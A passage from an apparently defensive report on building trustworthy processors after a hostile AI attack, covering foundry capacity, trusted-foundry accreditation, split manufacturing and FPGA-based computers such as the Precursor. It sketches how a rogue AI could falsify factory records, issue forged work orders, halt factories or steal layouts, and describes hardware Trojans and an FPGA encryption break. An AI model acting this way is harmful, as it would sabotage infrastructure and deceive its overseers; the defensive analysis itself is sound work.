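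The real number is slightly lower because the saw needs a gap between chips. Some chips will also have defects. If defects fall at random with density D, the share of chips without one is e^(−AD), where A is the area of a chip. At half a defect per square centimetre, which is plausible for an old and well-understood process, 84% of the chips would work, or about 715 per wafer. A standard batch of 25 wafers would yield nearly 18,000 working processors.

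World capacity is much larger. SEMI's *200mm Fab Outlook Report* (2026) puts it at 7.9 million wafers a month in 2026, up 3% in a year, across 227 high-volume factories. One percent of that would produce about 56 million working chips of Basilisk's size each month. The practical figure is lower because many of these factories make power electronics, sensors and other parts and aren't equipped for processors. One factory starting 10,000 wafers a month could still make 7 million of these chips a month.

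TrendForce's *Rising AI-Driven Demand for Power ICs and Capacity Cuts Fuels Potential 8-Inch* (2026) estimates that capacity will instead fall by 2.4% in 2026, because TSMC and Samsung are closing older lines. The two figures may be compatible, since TrendForce surveys foundries while SEMI also counts companies that make chips for themselves. TrendForce expects these factories to be 85 to 90% busy, which leaves some slack. Which foundries are closing lines matters more to a defender than total capacity, because a recovery would depend on the few that can make complex logic and have an open kit.

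Changing foundries is also harder for commercial customers than for hobbyists. TrendForce (2026) expects TSMC to spread its planned cuts on larger wafers over one to three years, partly because customers need time to approve a new supplier. Much of that time goes on testing whether the chips will last for years in a car or a factory. A water company that needed a controller next month could accept less-tested chips and keep spares.

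### Fast processors from old factories

A 130 nm factory can make much faster chips than Basilisk, which runs at 62 MHz. Intel made a 3.4 GHz processor at that node, 55 times Basilisk's clock speed.

| Processor | Node | Highest clock speed at that node | Transistors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel Pentium II | 350 nm | 300 MHz | 7.5 million |
| DEC Alpha 21264 | 350 nm | 600 MHz | 15 million |
| Intel Pentium III | 180 nm | 1.13 GHz | 28 million |
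| Intel Pentium 4 | 180 nm | 2 GHz | 42 million |
| Intel Pentium 4 | 130 nm | 3.4 GHz | 55 million |

Part of the difference comes from how the chips were designed. The Pentium 4 divided each instruction into at least 20 short steps, so signals had to cross only a few gates in each clock cycle. Large teams also drew the slowest circuits by hand instead of using layout software, and designed their own memory blocks.

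Intel's manufacturing process also contributed to the speed. Node names only loosely describe transistor size, and Intel's "130 nm" transistors had gates only about 60 nm long, while the shortest in SKY130 are 150 nm. Intel used copper wiring, which conducts better than the five layers of aluminium in SkyWater's process. The SkyWater kit's documentation includes a warning that designers should not assume they can reproduce results from other 130 nm processes. High speed also took a lot of power, nearly 90 watts for the fastest of these Pentium 4s.

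An open design team could copy the shorter steps and better memory blocks without changing the factory. Hand-drawn circuits would make the chip harder to inspect, because cell-by-cell inspection relies on standard cells. Arm's licensed processors are a more realistic target. Customers built them from standard cells, and at 130 nm they typically ran at 200 to 400 MHz. A new design made with an open kit would probably run near the bottom of that range or below it, because its transistors would be slower and the design software weaker.

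### What the factory itself has to trust

In August 2018 a virus shut down production equipment at TSMC, the largest foundry, and cost the company US$85 million. According to TSMC (2018), the virus spread after staff made a mistake while installing software for a new machine and then connected the machine to the company network. Two days later TSMC had restored 80% of the affected machines and expected to restore the rest the next day. According to its annual report, the virus was already in the equipment when TSMC bought it, and the firewalls failed to stop it spreading.

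TSMC found no damage to its data, and nothing in its account suggests that the virus changed any chips. But the incident shows that hostile software can reach production machines through a supplier, even in a very well-run factory and without anyone targeting it. TSMC has since introduced an automated system that blocks the installation of unprotected machines. If an AI could keep stopping factories this way, it could delay recovery without designing a hardware Trojan.

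Altering chips secretly is harder, and what intruders can do depends on which machines they control. Each machine follows a recipe, a list of settings such as temperature, gas flow or the dose of dopant. Most recipes apply the same settings across the whole wafer. Changing the dose in an ion implanter alters every exposed transistor on the wafer, so an intruder could make chips that fail after a few months but couldn't single out the transistors in a password check. Targeting specific transistors requires changing a pattern, which usually means changing a mask, so the masks deserve the most protection.

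Masks can also differ from the designer's file. According to the GF180 documentation, software generates some or all of the shapes on 18 of the 33 masks. Six masks consist entirely of generated shapes, and four of those control doping, which is hard to see under a microscope. To check generated shapes, a defender needs both the layout file and the rules that generated the shapes, and has to run the rules on a clean computer.

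Features are larger on a mask than on the chip, which makes them easier to inspect. Printing machines of this generation usually shrink the image by a factor of four or five, so a line 180 nm wide on the chip is at least 720 nm wide on the mask. An ordinary light microscope can resolve that, and the inspection leaves the mask usable. A defender would have to scan about 30 large plates with a motorised microscope, but could then lock them away and reuse them for every later batch.

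The factory stores its test results in a database as a map of good and bad chips. An intruder who edited the map could also make the assembly plant throw away good chips or package faulty ones. According to EmbeddedRelated, testers used to mark each faulty chip with a dot of ink, and an offline factory could do so again.

Running the whole factory offline is harder. Semiconductor Engineering describes a hypothetical factory that starts 50,000 wafers a month, with 50 printing machines, 18 ion implanters, 40 etching machines and 30 machines for depositing films. All 138 machines have control computers, and so do the measuring instruments that staff would use to check the machines' work. A smaller factory has fewer machines. Staff could carry wafers by hand, enter recipes from paper copies made before the attack, and measure sample wafers with instruments from another laboratory. They would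 still need spare parts, and a replacement control board from a supplier could introduce malicious software, as the new machine did at TSMC.

### New factories and very small ones

Building a new clean factory takes too long to help in the first years of a recovery. TSMC's plant in Kumamoto, Japan, which makes chips at 12 to 28 nm, took 32 months from the start of construction in April 2022 to mass production in December 2024, with generous government support and working suppliers. Private companies have little reason to build older-style plants in advance. EmbeddedRelated explains that existing factories paid off their equipment long ago, so a new one can't match their prices. It might be cheaper to keep a line that is about to close. TrendForce reports that Samsung is closing an 8-inch line with a capacity of more than 50,000 wafers a month and hasn't decided what to do with it.

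Minimal Fab, a system from Japan's national research institute AIST and its industrial partners, is an attempt to make the factory smaller. It uses wafers half an inch across, and each machine is about 30 cm wide. Wafers move between machines in sealed capsules, so the building needs no clean room. The system can print features of roughly half a micron, although its demonstration circuits have mostly been small and used larger features. It draws patterns directly from a file instead of using a mask, so a defender doesn't have to trust a mask maker. However, a compromised control computer could alter a single chip, and there would be no mask to inspect afterwards.

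Hobbyists can make only much simpler chips. In 2021 Sam Zeloof, a student working in his parents' garage, used second-hand equipment and a converted projector to make chips with 100 transistors, each with a gate 10 µm long. Even the 6502 processor needed 35 times as many transistors. If someone did make a whole processor this way, each copy would take days of skilled work.

Storing unpackaged chips before an attack would save far more time. Manufacturers already keep finished wafers in a "die bank" and package the chips when orders arrive. In an annual report that EmbeddedRelated quotes, Pericom Semiconductor said it could turn these wafers into finished products in three weeks or less. A government could order a few batches of an open processor now, take its time inspecting samples, and store the rest securely with the masks. Twenty-five wafers take up less space than a microwave oven.

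## Government-accredited trusted foundries

An old production line can make trustworthy chips only if nobody has tampered with it. Since 2004 the US military has managed this risk mainly by vetting the companies that make its custom chips, and it rarely takes the finished chips apart. The Defense Microelectronics Activity (DMEA), a Pentagon agency, checks the people who design, make and handle a chip, and the buyer relies on those checks to trust it. The chip isn't inspectable hardware until someone also compares it with its design.

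### How accreditation works

DMEA's *Trusted Supplier Program* bases trust on "assessing the integrity of the people and processes" behind a chip. The agency accredits companies separately for design, mask making, wafer manufacture, packaging and testing. It also accredits brokers, and aggregators that combine small orders.

A company must meet the requirements for accreditation at its own expense, according to NDIA's *Building Mission Assurance with Trusted Suppliers* (2024), slides from a defence industry association. It needs security-cleared staff and buildings, a system that tracks changes to each design, regular internal and external audits, and a documented chain of custody, which records who held the files, masks and wafers at each stage.

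Accreditation doesn't cover everything an accredited factory makes. The Department of Defense's *Assured Microelectronics Policy* (2014) warns that a supplier may not follow the trusted process unless the contract requires it. For example, SkyWater is an accredited foundry, but a hobbyist's chip from an ordinary SkyWater shuttle doesn't count as a trusted chip.

Military buyers must use accredited suppliers when a chip for an important system is custom-designed, custom-made or tailored to a military use. This rule covers few chips. In 2014 custom chips made up less than 2% of those bought by the Department of Defense, and most of the others were ordinary commercial parts. The department's *Assured Access to Trusted Microelectronics* (2025) tells buyers to use accredited suppliers "when available", and otherwise lets them rely on other evidence or on a method that the head of their service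 approves. Blessing (2025) points out in *A Recent History of US Semiconductor Policy, 1980-2025* that the Pentagon has often waived the requirement to save money or time.

The 2014 policy report also explains why the Pentagon doesn't rely on testing instead. Standard military tests catch damaged packages and crude counterfeits, but they miss flaws deliberately hidden inside the chip. Finding these flaws takes a long time and needs specialist skills and equipment.

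### From a government plant to Malta

The US government once had its own chip plant for secret work. The National Security Agency (NSA) opened the plant, called the Special Processing Laboratory, in 1990 and had National Semiconductor run it. But each new generation of chip factory cost more than the last, and military orders were far too small to pay for a new one.

In 2004 the Pentagon and the NSA started the Trusted Foundry Program and paid IBM for access to its factories. The Department of Defense's *OSD RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2008) describes a "take or pay" contract, in which the government pays for an agreed amount whether or not it orders the chips. The programme had a budget of about $42 million a year and later grew to include many smaller suppliers. However, *Trusted Defense Microelectronics* (2015), testimony from Congress's auditors at the GAO, found that only IBM,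 of 64 accredited suppliers, offered the advanced chips the military needed.

IBM was by then leaving the business. It was losing so much money on chips that it paid GlobalFoundries $1.5 billion to take its factories, in a deal that closed in July 2015. The main investor in GlobalFoundries was a fund owned by the government of the United Arab Emirates. According to the Potomac Institute, US officials responded by having the company put the former IBM business into a separate American subsidiary with its own security agreement.

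In 2018 GlobalFoundries stopped developing processes below 12 nm, and the Pentagon lost its trusted source of the most advanced chips. The company then sold one of the former IBM plants. DMEA accredited GlobalFoundries' newer factory in Malta, New York, in March 2023. According to Silicon Semiconductor's *U.S. Government accredits GlobalFoundries*, this gave the military 12 nm chips, the most advanced then available from any accredited supplier. The Pentagon turned to Intel for smaller features, and Intel received $3 billion in 2024 for a project called Secure Enclave. Blessing thinks the Pentagon still isn't ready for Intel to change its plans for commercial reasons too.

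### The plants available now

DMEA publishes its current list of suppliers online. The list had 62 sites in July 2014, including 17 foundries. An undated page from the old Trusted Foundry Program website gives a total of 49 suppliers. NDIA's slides show accredited processes ranging from 3 µm, roughly late-1970s technology, to 12 nm.

The Malta plant could make much faster processors than any factory with an open design kit. But its 12 nm design kit is secret, and infrared inspection can't resolve individual gates that small. The published electron microscope tests stop at 28 nm, so nobody has shown publicly how well that method works on Malta's 12 nm chips.

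SkyWater's 130 nm process is slower, but it has an open design kit, and infrared imaging can show the outlines of its gates. A defender who ordered an open processor from SkyWater under the trusted-foundry process could have a vetted supplier and a chip that is reasonably easy to inspect.

IonQ, which builds quantum computers, completed its purchase of SkyWater on 31 July 2026. SkyWater said in its announcement that it will keep its name and continue to serve all its customers, and it described itself as an accredited foundry. The Federal Trade Commission, which reviews mergers, had considered whether IonQ might shut rival quantum companies out of the factory or learn their secrets. Meador (2026), in *Statement of Commissioner Mark R. Meador*, judged that the evidence was too weak to justify stepping in, partly because those rivals can use other foundries. A defender who needs SKY130 chips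 could not switch to another foundry without a new layout. Nothing suggests that IonQ plans to drop the 130 nm process, but one Pentagon supplier has already changed its plans after a sale.

The government also still has its own plants. Sandia National Laboratories in New Mexico makes radiation-hardened chips for nuclear weapons, with features of about 350 nm. These chips keep working under radiation that would disrupt ordinary ones, and their designers often prefer old processes. A strong light microscope can resolve features that large, so Sandia's chips would be among the easiest modern chips to check. But the plant is small, and its existing customers already need its output.

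DMEA's agreements with suppliers also let it acquire their designs and manufacturing processes, so it can have old parts made on demand after a supplier discontinues them. In a recovery, those records could help engineers restart a process that its original owner had abandoned.

### Evidence from factory data

Clearances and guarded buildings are hard to introduce at the newest factories, most of which are abroad or serve commercial customers who won't pay for the extra security. The Pentagon's research office therefore began developing a rival approach called quantifiable assurance, which looks for tampering in the factories' own production records. Chip factories already record almost everything that happens to a wafer because small variations ruin chips. An unexplained delay might mean that someone had time to interfere with a batch, for example, and unusual settings might mean that the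 factory treated the military's wafers differently from everyone else's.

The approach grew out of a military satellite navigation receiver that needed a more advanced chip than any accredited factory could make. The receiver's managers proposed using a commercial foundry with extra checks and adding the secret military functions to the chip only after manufacture. They took more than two years to get permission.

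A congressional committee favored quantifiable assurance, which it expected to last longer than dedicated trusted foundries because it needs no cleared workers or classified buildings. The Pentagon was more cautious. It told its Inspector General that it couldn't plan a switch until quantifiable assurance had been shown to protect at least as well as trusted foundries. The committee worried that no security method could pass such a test, and the trusted foundry scheme hadn't passed one either.

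Congress asked the Air Force's chief scientist to settle the choice between trusted foundries and quantifiable assurance. *NDAA 2023 Mandated Independent Review of USD (R&E) Microelectronics Quantifiable Assurance Effort* (Coleman, 2023) reports that a panel of 27 experts thought the Pentagon didn't have to choose and should use both. In the panel's view, the trusted foundry scheme mainly protects secrets. It relies on the factory's normal practices to prevent tampering, but doesn't verify that they do. Quantifiable assurance checks for tampering directly, but can't keep classified designs away from people without clearances. The panel also objected to the name "quantifiable assurance" because it thought assurance can't be quantified.

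A defender who uses open designs has no secret to keep and cares only about tampering, so much of what the trusted foundry scheme does best is of little use to them.

In a pilot of quantifiable assurance, two defence contractors designed three chips, and Intel and GlobalFoundries made them. The designs were ready in December 2022, and the factories had finished the wafers by May 2023. Almost all the data the government wanted already existed, and reviewers of the design data found inconsistencies and vulnerabilities that the designers had missed. But the companies sent their data in different formats, licensing restrictions made it harder to share, and reviewers struggled with the volume. The pilot established that factories can supply the evidence, but it did not show how often that evidence would expose a real hardware Trojan.

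The panel also rated the risk of tampering as high in design, packaging, final testing and programming, and as medium to low in making masks and wafers. It argued that a change to the masks or wafers would be extremely hard to hide in a modern factory, yet the Pentagon had concentrated its protection on those steps. Several members worked for companies such as Intel, Qualcomm and Microsoft that stood to gain from wider use of commercial suppliers, although others came from the NSA and Sandia. The ratings are plausible for human attackers, and design is also where an AI would find it easiest to work. But the panel's confidence in wafer production depends on the factory's measurements, which an AI inside the factory's computers could falsify.

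### Splitting the work between two factories

Split manufacturing lets a chip designer use an advanced factory without trusting it completely. A chip's transistors need the most advanced machines, but its upper wires are wide enough for an older plant to make. The untrusted factory makes the transistors and the lowest wires, then ships the unfinished wafers to a trusted factory, which adds the rest of the wiring. The untrusted factory never sees how all the gates connect, so it shouldn't be able to tell which gates check a password. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, funded trials of the method in the 2010s.

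The missing wires are easy to guess because layout software puts connected gates close together to keep the wires short. A loose end on the unfinished chip therefore usually belongs with another one nearby. In 2013 Rajendran, Sinanoglu and Karri used this and similar clues to correctly restore 96% of the missing connections in test circuits. Designers can place gates less predictably, but this lengthens the wires and slows the chip.

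Open designs create a further problem, because anyone who has downloaded the layout file already knows the wiring. Imeson and colleagues, also in 2013, suggested a defence that works even when the attacker knows the whole netlist. The designer has the trusted factory add enough of the wires that each important gate looks the same as many others on the unfinished chip. If 50 gates look alike, an attacker has a 2% chance of picking the right one. The designer would have to keep the final layout secret until the wafers had left the first factory, but could then publish it. The extra wiring takes up space and slows the chip down.

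Even then, the first factory could still make all the transistors weak so that the chips fail early. The two factories must also align their layers very precisely and use the same wafer size, but most advanced plants use 300 mm wafers and many older ones use 200 mm. An AI that had stolen the full layout from the designer's computers would defeat the scheme, so it only helps if the design was done on clean machines.

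### What a hostile AI can get around

The government uses security clearances to judge whether a person is likely to be a spy or easy to blackmail. An AI that breaks into a foundry's network doesn't need a clearance or help from anyone who has one. A virus once reached production machines at TSMC through a supplier's new equipment, and accredited foundries buy much of their equipment and software from the same industry.

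The US government recognises part of this problem. On 25 August 2026 the NSA published two reports on threats to custom chips. Intelligence Community News' *NSA releases guidance to address threats in ASIC development* says they sort the threats into 18 categories, including attacks on computer systems and chip design software. According to Rambus, which sells chip security products, the guidance still starts with accredited suppliers but calls for extra checks unless those suppliers do all of the work. The following week, NSA (2026) warned that attackers are using AI to automate break-ins. These warnings concern people using AI as a tool, but an AI acting on its own could attack many suppliers at once.

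Of a trusted foundry's protections, physical custody works best against an AI. The AI can't physically reach masks in a locked room or wafers carried by a courier, as long as people keep the records on paper. Cleared workers also help, because an AI would need a person to swap a box, and people are harder to recruit if they expect to lose their jobs or go to prison for it. Cleared workers are less help against deception. An honest engineer will probably load the wrong mask file if she receives a convincing work order, so someone should confirm unusual orders in person or with a code agreed on paper.

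Audits are only partly reliable, because the AI may have falsified the factory's database. An auditor can still check what is really in the building by counting the wafers and comparing the masks with an old copy of the design. Some classified design work takes place on separate networks, which are harder to reach, but the design software on them still comes from commercial vendors, so a defender should use versions from before the attack.

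Quantifiable assurance looks weaker, since its evidence comes from the computers under suspicion. It would still have some value, because the AI would have to make the records of dozens of machines agree with one another. If the factory printed those records or sent copies elsewhere each day, the AI also couldn't rewrite them later without being noticed. But the approach suits highly automated factories, which give an AI the most opportunity to tamper. The panel noted that it adds little at old plants with no automation, where people already do the checking. When the threat is an AI, this reliance on people is a reason to choose the old plants.

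The trusted foundry scheme could also fill a gap in microscope inspection, which covers only a sample of the chips. Cleared couriers and locked storage make it harder for anyone to keep altered chips out of the sample or to swap the untested chips afterwards. An accredited plant could make and guard the chips while independent laboratories inspected the sample.

### Other countries

No US ally appears to run a scheme as broad as DMEA's. The nearest European equivalent is probably the certification of chips for passports and bank cards under Common Criteria, an international security standard. Evaluators test the chip and audit the sites that design and make it, including how they control access and protect their files. Many of the companies that run these sites have long experience guarding chips and keys, but certification doesn't include comparing each finished chip with its layout.

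Some governments own factories instead. Britain's Ministry of Defence bought a plant in Newton Aycliffe in 2024 to protect its military supply, but the plant makes gallium arsenide parts for uses such as radar and couldn't readily switch to processors. India's government owns a 180 nm factory in Mohali that is closer to what a defender would need, because it makes the processors for the country's space rockets. India is a partner of the United States but not a treaty ally.

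## Reprogrammable chips and the Precursor handheld

Making new chips takes months, even when a suitable design and a trustworthy factory are ready. A field-programmable gate array (FPGA) avoids that wait because its owner can turn an existing chip into a processor by loading a file. An FPGA is also harder to sabotage than an ordinary processor, since the people who make it don't know what circuit it will hold.

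### How an FPGA works

An FPGA is mostly a grid of thousands of identical blocks, each containing a few lookup tables and flip-flops. A lookup table is a tiny memory that takes the place of logic gates. One with four inputs stores 16 bits, one for each combination of inputs. The signal F from the first section turns off when A and B are both on or C and D are both on. To produce it, the owner stores a zero for the seven combinations that turn F off and a one for the other nine. Storing different bits would make the same table behave like a different gate.

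The flip-flops hold results from one clock cycle to the next. Wires run between the blocks, and a stored bit opens or closes each switch that joins two wires. The bitstream contains all of these bits, usually millions of them. Most FPGAs lose their settings when the power goes off, so they read the bitstream from a separate memory chip every time they start.

Software produces the bitstream much as it produces a chip layout. It translates the RTL into lookup tables and flip-flops, places each one on the grid, and then chooses the wires to connect them. Fixing a mistake in the processor therefore means building a new bitstream instead of paying for new masks.

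Huang estimates on Bunnie Studios that this flexibility makes an FPGA perhaps 50 times as expensive as a fixed chip with the same features, and its clock five to ten times slower.

### Why a Trojan is hard to aim

Every processor that runs Linux has one or a few flip-flops that record whether the current program has full control of the machine. *A Trustworthy, Free (Libre), Linux Capable, Self-Hosting 64bit RISC-V Computer* (Somlo, 2019) calls this the "privilege bit". In an ordinary processor, an attacker at the factory can find the bit in the layout and add a few gates that switch it on when a secret number appears, which gives every copy of the chip the same back door.

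On an FPGA with 30,000 flip-flops, the attacker has to choose a target before anyone has decided where the privilege bit will go. Suppose the attacker adds the gates to flip-flop 12,345. If one owner's software puts the privilege bit in flip-flop 4,071 and uses 12,345 to drive the display, setting off the Trojan spoils a few pixels. If another owner's software leaves 12,345 unused, the Trojan has no effect. If every position were equally likely, the back door would work on one computer in 30,000.

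The attacker can improve these odds by altering more flip-flops, but needs to alter 15,000 of them for an even chance of hitting the right one. Huang argues on bunnie studios that an attack this broad would make the chip noticeably larger, which an ordinary X-ray would show. He compares random placement to a common software defence, in which the operating system loads programs at unpredictable memory addresses so that an intruder can't jump to a known one. In his view, neither gives complete protection, but both require few resources and cause attackers a lot of trouble.

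Real placement is less random than in this example. The software places connected parts close together, and circuits that use a particular pin or memory block tend to stay near it. An attacker who had studied many builds of a popular processor could guess the right region, though probably not the exact flip-flop.

Random placement also makes the bitstream harder to check, because owners with different placements can't compare hashes. In Precursor, Huang's FPGA-based handheld, a number in the source code called the seed changes the placement, so two people who build with the same seed get identical files. They could pick a seed with dice, build on separate computers, and load the result only if the hashes match. This check is essential against an AI that is still active, because a compromised computer could put a Trojan directly into the bitstream, and random placement doesn't protect against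 that.

Designers of fixed chips can use a similar idea. *TPAD* (2015) describes a processor with extra circuits to detect Trojans. Programmable switches in those circuits are set only after manufacture, so the factory can't tell exactly what the circuits check. With 64 two-way switches, there are about 18 billion billion possible combinations, although an attacker may be able to narrow these down by studying the surrounding gates.

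### The parts that stay in place

Somlo concludes that a malicious factory could make an FPGA computer stop working, but couldn't make it act against its owner while appearing to work. Trimberger, an engineer at the FPGA maker Xilinx, had similarly argued that factory attacks on FPGAs were unlikely. Mal-Sarkar, Karam and colleagues (2016), in *Design and Validation for FPGA Trust under Hardware Trojan Attacks*, reply that some Trojans don't depend on the owner's design, because they target the ready-made blocks that sit in the same place on every chip.

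For example, a Trojan in the block that generates the clock could count clock cycles and, at a certain number, speed up the clock until the processor makes errors. At 100 MHz, a 48-bit counter would take about 33 days to reach its limit, so a few days of testing would not reveal it. Another Trojan turns an input pin into an output, which can cause a short circuit and damage the board.

The first two examples fit Somlo's conclusion because they only break the machine. In the third, a Trojan could copy the key that many FPGAs store on the chip to decrypt an encrypted bitstream, and leak it through small changes in power consumption. Somlo's conclusion is therefore too strong for a computer that holds secrets.

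The configuration engine, which loads the bitstream, is probably the most dangerous place for a Trojan. To alter the owner's processor during loading, a Trojan would first have to locate its parts, and random placement makes that difficult. But a Trojan there could also load an entirely different processor, supplied by the attacker, when it received a secret signal. Memory blocks are also a concern, since a Trojan inside one can respond to the data passing through it without any information about what the rest of the chip does.

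Mal-Sarkar and colleagues suggest several defences. The owner can run the clock while holding all other inputs constant and measure the power, because a hidden counter would keep switching and use a little extra. The owner can also build two copies of an important circuit and stop if their results differ, or add a third to show which is wrong. The copies should have different internal structures, so that the same Trojan is unlikely to trigger in all of them. Comparing copies can't catch a Trojan that steals a key without changing any results, but the power measurement might, if the Trojan's circuits switch during the test.

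Somlo points out that a regular grid is also easier to inspect than an ordinary processor. An altered block would look different from its thousands of neighbours, so an inspector could spot it without the maker's layout file. But this works least well for the configuration engine and the decryption block, which appear only once on each chip. The inspector would have to compare them across chips from different years.

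### The Precursor

The Precursor applies these ideas to a whole computer. It is a 7.2 mm thick handheld for private messages, calls and passwords, and it has the easily inspected keyboard and screen that Huang chose for Betrusted.

The Precursor contains two FPGAs. The larger one, a Xilinx Spartan-7, holds the owner's secrets and connects directly to the keyboard, screen and headphone socket. The smaller one manages the battery and the wifi chip, whose software only the manufacturer can inspect. The designers treat everything on the wifi side as hostile, like the rest of the internet. The Spartan-7 encrypts messages before passing them to the wifi side, which can't send anything back unless the Spartan-7 allows it.

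The trusted FPGA runs a 32-bit RISC-V soft core at 100 MHz. The processor and its ordinary connections take up about a fifth of the design's logic, and most of the rest consists of circuits that speed up encryption. One of these circuits does the arithmetic for secure messaging about 30 times as fast as the processor could.

Precursor has 16 MiB of working memory and 128 MiB of permanent storage outside the FPGA (a later section covers the encryption of external memory). The memory is small partly to save power and partly to force programmers to keep their software simple. The operating system, Xous, is written in Rust, a programming language that prevents many common memory errors. Huang wants one person or a small group to be able to read all of the code.

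He left out a camera because he had no way to inspect the chip inside one. The Precursor also has no built-in microphone, so it can record a conversation only when the owner plugs in a headset.

In March 2026 Huang gave the Precursor's price as about $600 in an update on Crowd Supply, the online shop that sells it and lists it as in stock. The successor chip, the Baochip-1x, is far cheaper but lacks random placement.

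### Keys made by the owner

Huang explains in Bunnie Studios' *Secure bootloader and self-provisioning* that the Precursor makes its own keys, so the factory can't keep copies. It combines random numbers from two sources, one inside the FPGA and one built from separate parts on the circuit board. The owner can test the second source with an oscilloscope.

The keys have to be in the bitstream, or they would disappear when the power went off. The Precursor therefore decrypts a copy of its bitstream, writes the new keys into it, and encrypts it again with a new encryption key of its own. It then blows fuses in the FPGA to store that encryption key permanently, and another fuse to make the chip reject any other bitstream.

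The keys are an exception to random placement. The Precursor can only write them into the bitstream at a known location, so the designers gave them a fixed position, and the design is public. An adversary at the factory who wanted Precursor keys would know which lookup tables to attack in any Spartan-7 made since the design came out in 2020.

Finally, the owner seals the device by fitting a metal lid over the trusted parts, dripping clear glue through its holes, and laying a small drawing on tissue paper over the wet glue. Anyone who opens the lid will damage the drawing, and the owner is likely to notice a forged replacement.

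### A permanent flaw in the encryption

*The Unpatchable Silicon* (Ender, Moradi and Paar, 2020) describes how to break the bitstream encryption of Xilinx 7-series FPGAs, the family that includes the Spartan-7. An attacker needs the encrypted bitstream and access to the chip's configuration port. They can then use a feature meant to help the FPGA recover from a failed start to read the decrypted bitstream one piece at a time. The attacker never learns the encryption key, but can read the design and create altered bitstreams that the chip will accept. Since the fault is in fixed circuitry, Xilinx can't repair the chips already sold.

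In Bunnie Studios' *Evaluating Precursor's Hardware Security*, Huang reports that his Precursor team tried to build a countermeasure suggested by Ender and colleagues, but found several easy ways around it. He concludes that the Precursor is only as tamper-resistant as the glue over its storage chip and configuration port. A well-equipped attacker could mill away the circuit board from behind and read the secrets within hours, though this would destroy the device and the owner would probably notice.

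Owners can keep the encryption key in battery-powered memory instead of fuses. Cutting the power erases the key, which makes the milling attack much riskier and lets the owner wipe the device in a fraction of a second. However, a flat battery also erases the key, and because of another oversight by Xilinx, a chip that uses the battery-powered key must also accept unencrypted bitstreams.

Huang chose the 7-series knowing that researchers had studied it closely. He preferred a chip with well-understood faults to one nobody had examined. In 2020 he knew of no reported back door or fully remote attack on it. Ruhr-Universität Bochum (2020) warned that the encryption attack can sometimes work remotely, presumably when a networked computer controls the configuration port.

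The flaw matters less for a computer that runs a water pump. The design is public and the machine may hold no secrets, so the main danger is that someone replaces the bitstream. Engineers can keep the configuration port off any network, and periodically remove the storage chip and compare its contents with a clean copy.

### Closed and open design software

The Precursor relies on closed software as well as closed silicon. In 2022, Betrusted's instructions for building the device's processor still required Vivado, Xilinx's own software, and a licence file. A compromised copy of Vivado could put a Trojan into every processor it built.

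Outsiders have worked out what most of the bits in a 7-series bitstream do, and the results are public. Huang argues that even without understanding every bit, people can tell when a bitstream switches on a feature that earlier ones left off, so a hidden feature would be noticed. He notes that someone could also write a tool to check the Precursor's bitstream and confirm that an internal port giving access to the chip's configuration is switched off.

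There is also a complete set of open tools for the 7-series, openXC7. Mender's *Building and packaging FPGA bitstreams for the Zynq-7000 (without Vivado!)* uses it to build a small design for a common teaching board. But the European funding programme NGI still lists openXC7 as an "early research demo", and the Precursor's processor is much harder to build than that small design.

Open tools are more mature for two families from the American company Lattice, the small iCE40 and the larger ECP5. Yosys translates the RTL, as it does for open chips, and a program called nextpnr places and routes the design. The manufacturer of the European GateMate FPGA itself recommends these open tools. *On the Design of a Slow Control Interlock System* (2026) uses them to build a safety circuit for the GateMate and reports that the chip loads its bitstream in milliseconds.

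Huang considered the ECP5 for the Precursor, but it uses two to four times as much power as the Spartan-7, and the battery would have been "dead by noon". A computer in a pumping station can plug into the wall, so the ECP5 looks like the better choice for most recovery work. The Precursor's design would still lose some speed on the ECP5 because its encryption circuits use multipliers specific to Xilinx chips, as Huang explains in a comment under bunnie's *Precursor*.

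### FPGAs with open designs

Open tools don't reveal what is inside the FPGA itself, so designers also need an open fabric, a published design for the grid of blocks and wires. *ARIANNA* (2025) cites three open programs that generate such fabrics: OpenFPGA, FABulous and PRGA. A designer can put the generated fabric through the same layout tools as any other RTL and have the chip made with an open design kit such as SKY130.

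This would give a defender the benefits of both approaches. At 130 nm, an inspector can see the outlines of the gates and compare the whole chip, including its configuration engine, with a published layout. The manufacturer still wouldn't know where on the chip the owner will put the privilege bit.

The main drawback is speed. Basilisk, the open Linux chip, runs at 62 MHz on a 130 nm process. If Huang's five- to tenfold penalty applies, a similar processor inside a 130 nm fabric would run at 6 to 12 MHz. It would also need far more silicon than a single chip can reasonably provide, so the first useful fabrics would hold only a small controller. Researchers have put small FABulous fabrics on SKY130 test chips. Much other work has not been manufactured. For example, *LaZagna* (2025) generated a 4 × 4 grid and laid it out with commercial software and a 45 nm design kit that no factory uses.

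### How fast soft cores run

Commercial FPGAs use newer processes, which makes up for much of the penalty. The table shows three working examples.

| Machine | FPGA | Soft core | Clock speed | Memory | Operating system | Design software |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precursor | Xilinx Spartan-7 | one 32-bit core | 100 MHz | 16 MiB | Xous | closed |
| ECPIX-5 board | Lattice ECP5 | one 64-bit core | 50 MHz | 512 MB | Linux | open |
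| VC707 board | Xilinx Virtex-7 | eight 64-bit cores | over 100 MHz | 8 GB | Linux | closed |

Somlo's ECPIX-5 machine has about the same clock speed as Basilisk but, unlike Basilisk, has enough memory to run its own design tools. *Fedora on Litex+RocketChip, Self-Hosting Demo* (Somlo, 2023) shows it starting Fedora, a full version of Linux, then installing Yosys and nextpnr and using them to build a bitstream for its own board. The recording lasts 4 hours and 45 minutes, and the bitstream only makes a light blink. Somlo says the machine can also rebuild its own processor, slowly.

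Somlo (2019), in *Field Stripping a Weapons System*, describes how a defender could use such a machine to stop relying on an ordinary PC. The PC first builds the design tools, the operating system and the bitstream. The FPGA computer then starts up and rebuilds all of them itself, after which the PC isn't needed. The PC could still pass on a Trojan hidden in the first compiler, so the defender should check that compiler by diverse double-compiling.

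The VC707 is much faster, but Somlo notes that it depends on Vivado, which can't run on the machine itself.

### What existing stocks could supply

An engineer who already has a board, a clean computer and a stored copy of the tools can have a working processor the same day. Nobody seems to count these boards, but if 2,000 universities and colleges each have 30 for teaching, there are 60,000. Staff could probably set up hundreds in a large city within days, and tens of thousands worldwide within a few weeks. Many have too little memory for Linux but could run a small controller.

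Some boards sold for other purposes contain FPGAs. Enjoy-Digital, an engineering firm, describes a $15 board made to drive large LED displays, with an ECP5, a network connection and a few megabytes of memory. During the pandemic, the firm's engineer used open tools to turn one into a small computer for switching an office PC on and off from home. Switching a pump would take much the same circuit. A big LED wall can contain dozens of these boards, so display installers may have useful stocks.

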